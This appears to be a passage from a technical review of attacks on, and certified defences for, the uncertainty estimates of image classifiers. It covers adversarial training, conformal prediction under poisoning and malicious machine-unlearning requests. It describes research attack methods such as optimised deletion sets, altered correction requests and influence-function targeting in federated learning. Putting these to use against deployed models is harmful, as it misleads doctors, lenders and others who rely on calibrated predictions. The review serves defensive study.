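Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label when someone alters the input. Researchers disagree about whether it also protects the reported uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked one adversarially trained model with ACE and concluded that the training gave no significant robustness. Zeng and colleagues (2022) used unfamiliar images to fool adversarially trained ensembles, though less often than ensembles without that training. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects uncertainty well enough to make a dedicated defence unnecessary.

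Their theoretical argument concerns a problem with two classes, A and B. Suppose that a share $z$ of the inputs that look like $x$ belong to A. Ordinary training reaches its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of exactly $z$. In adversarial training, an attacker can lower the probability of the true class by some amount $\beta$, whichever class that is. If the model gives A a probability of $\alpha$ on the unaltered input, the expected loss is

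$$-z \log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best probability is 0.74 instead of 0.9. It is lower because B is sometimes the true class, and the attacker makes a confident model's loss very high in those cases. The resulting theorem is that an adversarially trained model's predictions on unaltered inputs have at least as much entropy as an ordinary model's.

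The proof assumes unlimited training data, which removes epistemic uncertainty. It also assumes that training has reached an equilibrium at which the attacker's reach $\beta$ no longer changes, and that the attacker can shift the probability equally far for both classes. Uncertainty means entropy throughout. Ledda and colleagues describe the theory as a compass for research and acknowledge that real problems may not meet its assumptions.

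Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model's uncertainty before an attack, not how far an attacker can move it. In the example, suppose an attacker can move the probability by 0.2 in either direction, up to a maximum of 1. The ordinary model's probability then ranges from 0.7 to 1, and its entropy from 0 to 0.61. The adversarially trained model's probability ranges from 0.54 to 0.94, and its entropy from 0.23 to 0.69, which is almost the maximum for two classes. The attacker can't make the adversarially trained model look certain, but can bring it closer to maximum uncertainty than the ordinary model can be brought.

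The theorem therefore supports only protection against overconfidence attacks. For underconfidence attacks, Ledda and colleagues argue separately that entropy peaks at the decision boundary and that adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach. In effect, they claim that training reduces $\beta$, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They ran an overconfidence and an underconfidence attack on each image, using 150 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The uncertainty span is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacks reached. On CIFAR-10, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models, out of a possible 2.30. The other model had a span of 0.15, but its design interferes with gradients, so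 Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable. On ImageNet, the spans were between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

These figures don't show how much adversarial training helped, because the classification tests included no undefended model. The journal version (2025) adds one comparison, on networks that label every pixel of an image. Ledda and colleagues measured an average span of 2.64 for an undefended network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also have different architectures, which may explain some of the difference.

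The experiments agree with the theorem that adversarially trained models are underconfident. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 models had an average confidence below their accuracy. After the overconfidence attack, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were still not overconfident. This resistance comes with poor calibration on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span was right 86% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 47%. Obadinma and colleagues found the same pattern in three leaderboard models for CIFAR-100. The attack raised the ECE of one of them only from 0.190 to 0.209, but they considered even the original 0.190 too high for uses that depend on calibration.

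A developer could try to correct the underconfidence with a temperature below 1. But a temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, so it also doubles any shift in the logits that an attacker causes. Correcting the underconfidence this way would probably remove some of the protection.

A model's resistance to label changes does not reliably indicate how robust its uncertainty estimates are. One CIFAR-10 model kept the right label on 63.9% of images under ordinary attacks, a higher share than seven of the other models, yet it had the largest uncertainty span. The model with the smallest reliable span kept the right label on only 52.5%.

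Ledda and colleagues also mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 800 from classes the models had never learned, and altered only the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. They measured how often an unfamiliar photograph had higher entropy than a familiar one, which would be 50% by guessing. For five of the six models tested, this rate fell from 82–84% to 64–68%. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, so the unfamiliar photographs usually had lower entropy than the familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues say that adversarially trained models avoid the complete failure seen in undefended ones, but this is true of only five of these six.

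### Where the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things. Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of one input. Galil and El-Yaniv measure how the predictions rank by confidence, which also depends on how far apart the scores were before the attack. Suppose an undefended model gives a correct prediction a confidence of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.60, and the attacker can move each by 0.3. Lowering the first to 0.65 and raising the second to 0.90 reverses their order. An adversarially trained model might start at 0.55 and 0.45 and allow a shift of only 0.1. The scores can then become 0.45 and 0.55, so the order still reverses, although the attacker can move each score only a third as far.

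Ledda and colleagues argue that a small span limits every attack on uncertainty, including ACE, because all such attacks combine raising and lowering uncertainty. A small span does limit how far each score can move, but the harm isn't necessarily small, because adversarial training also brings the scores closer together.

The results of Zeng and colleagues and of Obadinma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces the damage but leaves much of it. On CIFAR-100, for example, it lowered the ECE under attack from 0.606 to 0.431 for the ResNet, but only from 0.616 to 0.519 for the ViT.

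The two studies conflict over the ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant protection, whereas five of the six models in the test with unfamiliar photographs still ranked images better than chance. That test moved only the unfamiliar images and only in one direction, which is easier to withstand than ACE. But Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion rests on a single model. Running ACE on the 23 leaderboard models would largely settle the question, but neither group did so. The claim that adversarial training makes a dedicated defence unnecessary is too strong for the present evidence.

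### Bounds on confidence and calibration error

Most certificates for changed inputs rely on randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. The average changes slowly as the input moves, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average confidence is $p$, and an attacker moves the input by a distance of at most $r$, the new average lies between

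$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.84$ and a distance of half a standard deviation, the confidence must stay between 0.69 and 0.93.

Emde and colleagues use such intervals to certify calibration. Given labelled test inputs and an interval for each prediction, they look for the worst calibration an attacker could cause. Each prediction contributes separately to the Brier score, so a formula gives the bound. The worst-case ECE depends on which bin each prediction ends up in, and they find it only approximately.

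The certificate covers changes to test inputs, provided the model itself is intact. The distance $r$ is the length of the whole change, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large $r$. Changing each of 150,000 pixel values by one brightness level out of 255 gives a distance of about 1.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower bound on a confidence of 0.84 then falls to 0.02, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing against an attack that most people could not see.

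Obadinma and colleagues applied an earlier smoothing certificate for confidence to images they had already attacked. The certified lower bounds were about the same as for the original images, but the smoothed classifier was less accurate on the attacked ones. The researchers suggest continuing to look for other defences because of the computation the method requires and the accuracy it loses.

### Conformal sets that allow for changed inputs

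The usual coverage guarantee does not hold for altered test inputs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Gendler and colleagues (2022) restored the guarantee by combining conformal prediction with randomised smoothing.

The defence adds a safety margin to the score cutoff. In the hospital example, the method keeps every label with a score of at most 0.75, where a higher score means a poorer fit. Suppose smoothing guarantees that no allowed change can move a score by more than 0.06. The hospital then keeps every label with a score of at most 0.81. If the true diagnosis scored at most 0.75 on the original scan, it scores at most 0.81 on the altered one, so it stays in the set. The sets still contain the true diagnosis at least 80% of the time.

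The hospital applies this margin to every scan, attacked or not, which can make the sets larger. For the doubtful scan, "inflamed" has a score of 0.80, so the set now contains all three diagnoses. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) criticises smoothing methods for producing such conservative sets. It uses neural network verification instead, which bounds a particular network's possible outputs over all allowed changes to an input.

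Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) use tighter bounds on the scores to make the prediction sets smaller, and extend the guarantee to tampered calibration data. To see how this can work, suppose an attacker may have changed the label of one of the hospital's nine calibration scans. Without the change, the eighth-lowest score would have been no higher than the ninth-lowest score the hospital now sees, which is 0.90. Using 0.90 as the threshold is therefore safe whichever scan was changed. The guarantee covers changed features and labels but, according to Scholten and Günnemann (2024) in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, not inserted or deleted calibration examples.

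All these methods protect coverage, but an attacker can make the label sets too large to be useful without reducing coverage. With the margin in place, an allowed change can add any label whose original score was at most 0.87. The optimal size attack (OPSA), from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), searches for the change to an input that enlarges the label set most, whatever error rate the user has chosen. The same paper proposes a matching defence, OPSA-AT, which trains the model on the altered inputs with an objective designed for conformal prediction. In the paper's experiments, OPSA caused more uncertainty than earlier attacks, and models trained with OPSA-AT resisted both OPSA and other attacks better.

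This is an empirical defence. A developer could add a guarantee by altering the calibration examples with the same attack, since calibration and test examples would then be exchangeable again. But the guarantee would hold only against an attacker who used exactly that attack on every input.

### Reliable prediction sets

Scholten and Günnemann certify conformal prediction against poisoning of both the training and the calibration data. Their certificate applies to each label set separately, unlike the usual guarantee of average coverage. A set is coverage reliable if the attacker can't remove any label from it, and size reliable if the attacker can't add one. This rules out the case where average coverage stays at 80% while a targeted group of patients gets misleading sets.

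The method, called reliable prediction sets (RPS), limits how much any one example can influence the result:

1. Split the training data into $k_t$ parts by a rule that depends only on the input itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by $k_t$ and uses the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part, with a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
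3. For a new input, let $\pi_y$ be the share of classifiers that vote for label $y$. The smoothed score is $s(x,y) = e^{\pi_y} / \sum_i e^{\pi_i}$, and here a high score means a good fit.
4. Split the calibration data into $k_c$ parts by the same kind of rule. Compute a threshold from each part and use it to build a label set for the new input.
5. Output the labels that appear in a large enough majority of these $k_c$ sets.

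The splitting rule limits the effect of inserting or deleting an image. It assigns each image to a part using only that image's pixels, so removing an image affects only one classifier. If the developer instead filled the parts in order, removing the first image would shift every later one and could change all the classifiers.

Suppose ten classifiers vote on a scan, six for benign, three for malignant and one for inflamed. The smoothed scores are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. An attacker who changes one training example can change at most one classifier's vote, so the score for malignant must stay between 0.28 and 0.35. That classifier also votes on the calibration scans, so the threshold can move. The certificate bounds every calibration score in the same way to find the highest and lowest possible thresholds. A label is certain to stay in the set if its lowest possible score is at least the highest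 possible threshold.

Calibration poisoning is easier to limit, because each changed example affects only one of the $k_c$ sets. A label must appear in a minimum number of sets, which is calculated from a binomial distribution. With 22 parts and a promised coverage of 90%, that minimum is 18. If an attacker changes four calibration examples, a label that appeared in all 22 sets still appears in at least 18, so it stays. With five changes it could drop to 17, so the method can't certify any label's place in the set. Adding a label is much harder. For example, a label that appeared in two sets would still be excluded after 15 changes.

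The majority rule can fall short of the promised 90% average coverage. The proof sketch treats the 22 sets' misses as independent, but all the sets are for the same test image, so they tend to miss the true label together. At this coverage level, the method allows calibration parts as small as nine examples. With parts of that size, each part's threshold is its lowest score, and the true label appears in at least 18 of the 22 sets only if its score reaches the 18th-lowest threshold. If no scores are tied, this happens about 84% of the time. In the experiments, with about 45 images per part, coverage was 90.2%, so the shortfall may be small in practice. The shortfall doesn't affect the certificates that labels will stay in or out of a set.

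Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images. The table shows the share of test images whose label sets they could certify against the stated number of changes.

| Data the attacker may change | Parts | Average set size | Changes allowed | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 0.94 | 4 | 93% (no label removed) |
| Calibration | 22 | 0.94 | 15 | 87% (no label added) |
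| Training | 100 | 3.18 | 4 | 34% (no label removed) |
| Both | 100 and 40 | 3.41 | 3 of each | 31% (no label removed) |

Protecting against training poisoning increases the average prediction set from about one label to more than three out of ten, partly because each classifier is trained on only a hundredth of the data. The protection is also weak, because the certificate covers very few changes. The smallest share of poisoned images in the attack by Li and colleagues, 0.5%, would be about 250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, enough to reach all 100 classifiers. Splitting the data into more parts would raise the limit, but each classifier would then have less data to learn from. Scholten and Günnemann note that this loss of accuracy is worse on larger datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

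### Which changes each guarantee covers

The guarantees differ in what they bound and in what they allow the attacker to change.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Changed test inputs | Changed or relabelled stored examples | Inserted examples | Deleted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified calibration (Emde and colleagues) | Calibration error | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smoothed conformal sets (Gendler and colleagues) | Average coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
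| Conformal sets from network verification | Average coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tighter conformal bounds (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | Average coverage | Yes | Calibration data | No | No |
| Reliable prediction sets | Labels in each set | No | Training and calibration data | Training and calibration data | Training and calibration data |

Only reliable prediction sets cover deletion. Scholten and Günnemann measure an attack by the number of examples the attacker inserts, deletes or relabels. Changing an example's features by any amount counts as one deletion and one insertion.

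The certificate therefore applies to some forms of machine unlearning. If someone asks for four training images to be deleted, the developer can retrain the classifiers that used them, at most four out of 100, on the rest of their data. This gives exactly the same result as training without those images, so the certificate holds even if the person chose the four images to do as much damage as possible. It doesn't hold if the developer adjusts the existing parameters to approximate retraining, because the proof assumes that each classifier was fully trained on its own part of the data. It also gives no guarantee once the total number of deletions, in one request or several, exceeds the certified number.

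## What attacks on uncertainty leave out about unlearning

A hospital that trained a model on patients' scans may later have to remove some of those scans. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, contains the right to be forgotten, and *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives it as a common reason for unlearning requests. A trained model can retain information about individual examples, so the hospital has to change the model as well as delete the files. This can change the model's confidence in scans that nobody asked to delete.

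### How developers remove data from a trained model

The most direct method of unlearning is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, especially if requests arrive often. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SISA that takes less. It divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With five shards, a single deletion takes about a fifth of the computation of a full retraining, but a batch of requests that affects all five shards takes about as much as a full retraining.

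Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters instead. The first-order method takes one step:

$$\theta^{u} = \theta^* - \tau\Bigl(\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde z;\theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta^*)\Bigr).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $Z$ is the set of examples to remove, $\tilde Z$ is the set of any corrected versions that replace them, and $\tau$ is the step size. If nothing replaces the removed examples, the first sum disappears and the update becomes $\theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta^*)$. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, so adding it raises the loss on the deleted examples. Gradient ascent, another popular method, consists of such steps. The second-order method replaces $\tau$ with the inverse Hessian, as in the influence functions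 that Li and colleagues used to choose poison.

The earlier one-parameter model fits the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with their mean, 5. Retraining without the 8 gives 4. The gradient for the 8 is −3, so the first-order method with $\tau = 0.1$ gives $5 - 0.3 = 4.7$, and the second-order method, with a Hessian of 4, gives $5 - 3/4 = 4.25$. Both leave the parameter too close to the deleted number. A step size of 1/3 would have given exactly 4 and 1/2 would have overshot to 3.5, but a developer who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know which to choose.

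Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, give a formal standard. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has the same distribution as a model trained only on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning meets a weaker standard if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in E] \le e^{a}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in E] + b,$$

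with small constants $a$ and $b$. Suppose that retraining would produce a model with over 95% confidence in a certain wrong diagnosis 1% of the time. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, unlearning can raise this to at most 1.1%. An attacker would gain almost nothing from the approximation itself. However, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* notes that approximate methods often come without formal guarantees.

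### Whether earlier attacks considered deletion

In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the first attack on uncertainty through deletion requests. They cite four earlier works on the security of uncertainty estimates and object that these works "do not consider the risks of malicious unlearning attacks during the unlearning process". Four of the paper's five authors had co-written one of those works, the poisoning attack on conformal prediction, so the criticism applies to their own research too.

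| Work | What the attacker controls | When the attacker acts | Does the model change after deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | Unfamiliar test images | When the model makes a prediction | No |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2023 | Correctly labelled training images | Before training | No |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | A small share of the training images | Before training | No |
| Obadinma and colleagues, 2024 | Test images | When the model makes a prediction | No |

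The claim is correct for all four cited attacks. Two of them change what the model learns but end before anyone uses it, and the other two do not change the model. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack and those of Ledda and colleagues also alter only test inputs, so the gap extends beyond the four cited attacks. Among defences, Scholten and Günnemann's certificate does cover deleted examples.

This does not show that the gap matters. Deletion might be just another form of poisoning, with the same effects and the same defences.

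### How deletion differs from poisoning

There are several reasons to expect a difference. Most of them are arguments and not measurements, because none of the four works tested them.

Unlike someone who poisons training data, a person who asks for a deletion can query the finished model first, find a patient or loan applicant whose confidence score is worth changing, and then choose which data to withdraw. But this attacker is also more limited in some ways, because a deletion can only remove data, and the attacker has to control data that the developer used.

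Filters against poisoning, such as the EPIC defence that Li and colleagues tried, are designed to detect examples that do not belong in the training set. In a malicious deletion, the deleted examples and the remaining ones are all genuine, so these filters have nothing to detect. The developer could instead look for suspicious patterns in the requests, such as 20 requests to delete very similar scans. But patients with the same rare disease might have an honest reason to withdraw their data together, and the law may not allow the hospital to refuse.

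Exact retraining does not solve the problem if the remaining data are skewed. Suppose the training set contains 100 similar-looking scans, of which 80 are benign and 20 malignant. A well-calibrated model gives such a scan an 80% probability of being benign. If an attacker withdraws 15 of the malignant scans, 80 of the remaining 85 are benign, and a perfectly retrained model gives a probability of 94%. The predicted label is still benign, but the doctor now has less reason to check it. To lower the probability to 56%, the attacker would have to withdraw 55 benign scans, so in this example an overconfidence attack needs far fewer deletions than an underconfidence attack.

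Zhao and colleagues state a theorem that limits the damage for simple models. If the loss has gradients of length at most $L$ and curvature of at least $M$, then removing a forget set $D_f$ from $N$ training examples and retraining moves the parameters by at most $2L|D_f|/(MN)$. Deleting 1% of the data moves them by at most $0.02L/M$, which also limits how far any confidence score can move. Neural networks generally do not meet the curvature condition, so a hospital with a deep network cannot rely on this limit.

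Settings that the developer chose before the deletion may no longer fit the model afterward. Suppose temperature scaling found $T = 2$ for an overconfident model, which turned logits of 3, 1 and 0 into a confidence of 0.63. If unlearning then halves the logits, the model's confidence is 0.63 without any scaling, and a developer who keeps $T = 2$ reports 0.48. A conformal threshold can become outdated in the same way. If unlearning raises each of the hospital's nine calibration scores by 0.10, the old threshold of 0.75 covers seven of the nine scans instead of eight. The correct threshold would be 0.85.

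Recomputing these settings after every deletion repairs average coverage, but it can't repair a distortion that affects only one group of patients. It also requires an intact calibration set, and the hospital may have to delete some calibration scans because they are patient records too. An attacker can therefore lower coverage without changing the model. If the attacker withdraws the two scans with the highest scores, 0.75 and 0.90, seven remain. The required position is $\lceil 8 \times 0.8 \rceil = 7$, and the threshold falls to 0.58. The doubtful scan from before had the set {benign, malignant} and now gets only {benign}. The threshold is now the seventh-lowest of the original nine scores, so the sets contain the true diagnosis about 70% of the time instead of the promised 80%.

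Earlier tests also go out of date after a deletion. The audit by Rabanser and colleagues checks one committed model, so the owner would have to repeat it for each new version, which is slow for a large network.

### Withdrawing genuine data to cause errors

Other researchers have studied malicious deletion requests, but mostly as a way to make a model give wrong answers. A survey, *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), divides these attacks by whether the attacker has to prepare them in the training data. In one kind of prepared attack, the attacker plants poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, then requests the deletion of the canceling examples. The model passes tests until the deletion activates the poison. The same method could presumably hide distorted confidence from a calibration audit.

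Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker who prepares nothing and only withdraws genuine training data. Each example that the attacker could withdraw gets a weight $\omega$ of 1 for deletion or 0 for keeping. Trying every combination would take too long, so the attack allows weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each example's contribution to the unlearning update by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(2\omega - 1)}}.$$

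With $\varphi = 10$, a weight of 0.7 counts as 0.98 and a weight of 0.3 as 0.02. The formula is smooth, so the attacker can follow a gradient, yet nearly every example ends up either deleted or kept. The attack simulates the unlearning update with these weights and adjusts the weights until the model gives a chosen test input the wrong label the attacker wants.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 80% of attempts against first-order unlearning and 82% against second-order unlearning, compared with 8% and 10% for random deletions. Against SISA, it succeeded in 67% of attempts, compared with 13% for random deletions. SISA retrains the affected models on the remaining data, so this is evidence that exact unlearning does not stop an attacker who chooses the forget set well. On a dataset of diabetes health surveys, the attack succeeded in every attempt against first-order unlearning and in 74%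 against SISA. Random deletions also succeeded in 47% of attempts against SISA on that dataset, so retraining alone must have changed many of those predictions.

The damage also spread to similar inputs. After an attack on one CIFAR-10 image, the same deletions led the model to give the wrong label to 85% of the 50 images most like it. In black-box tests, where any wrong label counted as success, deletion requests chosen using a ResNet-18 worked in 86% of attempts against a VGG-16 and 75% against a MobileNetV2.

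The attacker may need a lot of data. One experiment deleted 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 to 2,500 images, all from one class. Few individuals contribute that much, so a data supplier or a coordinated group is a more likely attacker.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker owns no training data and tampers with other people's requests as they arrive, for example by turning a deletion into a slight modification. The attacker tries to move the model's parameters towards those of a target model. Zhao and colleagues took their targets from the misclassification attack, but the method also allows a target that is accurate and badly calibrated.

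Attackers can also choose deletions to damage something other than accuracy. *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024) designs deletion requests to bias a model's predictions without changing its overall performance, so that the owner does not notice. This resembles a label-preserving attack on uncertainty, but it targets fairness between groups.

### Requests that contain altered data

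The 2023 attack by Qian and colleagues exploits services that let people correct their data as well as delete them. The attacker claims that some training images contain noise and asks the developer to replace them with supposedly cleaned versions, which differ from the originals by at most 8/255 per pixel. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered images in three of five SISA shards. Requests to replace 6% of the training images made the model label a bird as a dog in 75% of attempts, and requests to replace 10% did so in 97.5%.

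The same study proposes a defence in which the developer computes the gradient of each example after the update, looks for replaced images whose gradients differ from those of their class, and removes their influence. This reduced the attack's success rate against SISA to 5% or less. The defence probably would not work if the attacker withdrew whole images, because nothing malicious would remain in the training set to inspect.

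*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attacks federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. In one example, competing banks build a credit model together, and one bank wants a rival's customer to get a low rating. It uses influence functions to find which of its own records most affect the customer's rating, moves their features closer to the customer's, and asks the server to unlearn them. The model then forgets more about that customer than it should. Requests to unlearn only 0.3% of the data achieved an 80% success rate. The researchers report that withdrawing the same records unaltered was ineffective, mainly because the server averages over all the banks. Deleting genuine data may therefore be a weaker threat in federated learning than when one company holds all the data.

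### Requests for data the model never saw

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, study a different weakness: unlearning methods assume that the forget set comes from the training data, but a developer who has not kept the data may be unable to check. The attacker slightly alters a few training images and requests deletion of the altered copies. To choose the changes, the attacker simulates the unlearning step, measures the resulting loss on the remaining training data and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.

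An attacker with full access to the model, submitting 10 to 100 images per request, reduced test accuracy to as little as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The developer unlearned the images by gradient ascent, and adding terms to preserve accuracy did not help. The black-box results are less clear. The paper's summary gives a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show a fall of at most 38 percentage points, which would leave about 50%. The black-box attacker also needs to know the loss after a trial unlearning run for each candidate request, which few outsiders could get.

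A linear model shows how small changes can do so much damage. Its weight vector is the sum of its $n$ training examples, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, and has a length of roughly $\sqrt{n}$. Unlearning subtracts the examples requested for removal. If the attacker shifts $m$ of these examples by $\epsilon$ each along the weight vector, in the direction that matches each example's label, unlearning subtracts an extra $\epsilon m$ from the vector's length. Once $\epsilon m$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, the vector points the other way and every predicted label flips. With 10,000 training examples and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this takes about 200 requests.

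The same calculation suggests an attack on confidence, which Huang and colleagues did not study. With 100 requests instead of 200, the vector loses half its length but keeps its direction, so every score halves and every label stays the same. If the model converted its scores into probabilities in the usual way, a confidence of 90% would fall to 75%.

Deletion requests are hard to check because an honest user may send a compressed copy of the original image, so the developer has to tolerate small differences. When the attacker kept the changes small, most of the similarity checks rated malicious images as closer to the originals than honest compressed copies were. A better solution is to search the stored training data for the closest match and delete that match instead of the submitted image. Retraining without the requested data would also stop the attack, because removing an example that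 was never in the training set changes nothing.

The attacker can then only choose which genuine examples to put in the forget set. Huang and colleagues tested this by trying 3,000 random selections for each size of forget set. When gradient ascent was used to unlearn ten images, the error rate on the remaining training data was 30.9% for the worst selection and 3.8% for a normal one. With exact unlearning, even the worst of 500 selections did little harm, though the harm grew slightly with larger forget sets.

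This last result need not conflict with the 67% success rate against SISA, because the two experiments measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured average error and picked selections at random, whereas Zhao and colleagues targeted one test image and optimised the selection. Exact retraining appears to protect average accuracy much better than it protects a single prediction. If the same is true of confidence, the greater risk is to particular patients or customers.

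| Attack | What the requests contain | What the researchers measured | One result and its setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Genuine training data | Chosen wrong label on a chosen input | 82% success on CIFAR-10 (second-order unlearning) |
| Qian and colleagues, 2023 | Altered versions of training images | Chosen wrong label on a chosen input | 97.5% success against three of five SISA shards |
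| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Training records with altered features | Wrong label for a chosen customer | 80% success with 0.3% malicious requests |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Images the model never saw | Accuracy on all inputs | 3.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (gradient ascent) |

None of these attacks, therefore, used deletion to target uncertainty. The results of the deletion attacks still suggest that confidence is vulnerable. To change a label, an attacker first has to lower the model's confidence in the right one, so some of the failed attempts may have been successful underconfidence attacks that nobody counted. The results do not show whether deletion can also make a model overconfident, because none of these experiments tried to raise confidence while keeping the label.

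The urgency depends on how many developers use unlearning. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few systems had adopted unlearning.

### What honest unlearning does to uncertainty

To judge how much harm a malicious request does, a developer needs to know the effect of an honest one. There is little evidence on this. According to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, researchers compare most approximate methods with retraining by accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and test data. As a baseline for their attack, Qian and colleagues deleted random examples with the first-order method. The expected calibration error of the softmax scores stayed at 0.100 on CIFAR-10 and rose only from 0.204 to 0.209 on CIFAR-100, but it rose from 0.139 to 0.191 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

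Averages like these can hide large local changes. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones example by example and found that the two could look alike on average but differ sharply on examples that nobody had asked to delete. A patient whose scan resembles a deleted one may therefore get a different confidence score even if no one intended it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, used conformal prediction to test whether a model has forgotten its forget set. Developers often take misclassification of the forgotten images as a good sign, but the true label may still be in the conformal set, which the researchers call fake forgetting. They had a network trained on CIFAR-10 unlearn 5,000 random images and built conformal sets with a target coverage of 95%. Fine-tuning here means training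 further on only the remaining data, and the random-label method trains the model on the forgotten images with random labels.

| Method | Forgotten images misclassified | True label still in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 431 | 132 (31%) |
| Fine-tuning | 192 | 112 (58%) |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 (46%) |

When they deleted half the training data, the shares rose to 57%, 67% and 68%.

The row for retraining shows why these shares must be interpreted carefully. A retrained model was never trained on the forgotten images, so it can't have memorised them. It can still recognise a forgotten photograph of a dog because it has learned from photographs of other dogs. Since the forgotten images are new to this model, a conformal set with 95% coverage should contain the true label for about 95% of them. Shi and colleagues say that they do not claim retraining produces fake forgetting. Comparing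 coverage is more informative. The sets contained the true label for 94% of the forgotten images after retraining, but for 98% to 99% after fine-tuning. The higher coverage is a sign that the fine-tuned model still recognises those images better than new ones.

To remove it, they add a term to the unlearning loss:

$$\max\bigl(\bar q - S(x, y),\, -\Delta\bigr),$$

where $S(x,y)$ is the conformal score of the true label, $\bar q$ is the current threshold and $\Delta$ is 0.01. The term falls until the true label's score is 0.01 above the threshold, which pushes the label out of the set. With the hospital's threshold of 0.75, the true diagnosis of a forgotten scan would end up with a probability of at most 0.24. Adding the term to fine-tuning brought the share of misclassified forgotten images to within 0.7 percentage points of retraining, compared with 4.8 points before.

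Other methods also change uncertainty on purpose. *LoTUS* (2025) modifies the model's output probabilities and uses a bound from information theory to limit how much uncertainty it adds. In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) aim for prediction sets that miss the true label for a chosen group, such as one user's data, while coverage stays valid for everyone else. This is useful if the aim is to remove information, but it also resembles the overconfidence attack of Li and colleagues, in which the targeted patients' sets no longer contain the right diagnosis. Although nobody has tested this, an attacker who requests deletions from such a system might get part of the attack from the unlearning method itself, particularly if the effect spreads to similar patients.

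Shi and colleagues also report the most detailed figures on ordinary inputs. They removed 10% of the training data from a Vision Transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and built conformal sets for its test images.

| Method | Test accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.0% | 94.9% | 1.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.9% | 94.7% | 2.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 84.1% | 95.0% | 2.44 |
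| *LoTUS* | 78.6% | 94.9% | 3.71 |
| Random labels | 81.4% | 95.2% | 8.57 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how unlearning affects uncertainty. The random-label method was more accurate than *LoTUS*, but its conformal sets were more than twice as large. Its accuracy was less than five points below that of retraining, but its sets averaged nearly nine labels, compared with about two for retraining. An honest deletion request can therefore reduce the usefulness of conformal sets as much as an underconfidence attack, and the effects of an attacker's request would be hard to distinguish from those of a badly chosen unlearning method.

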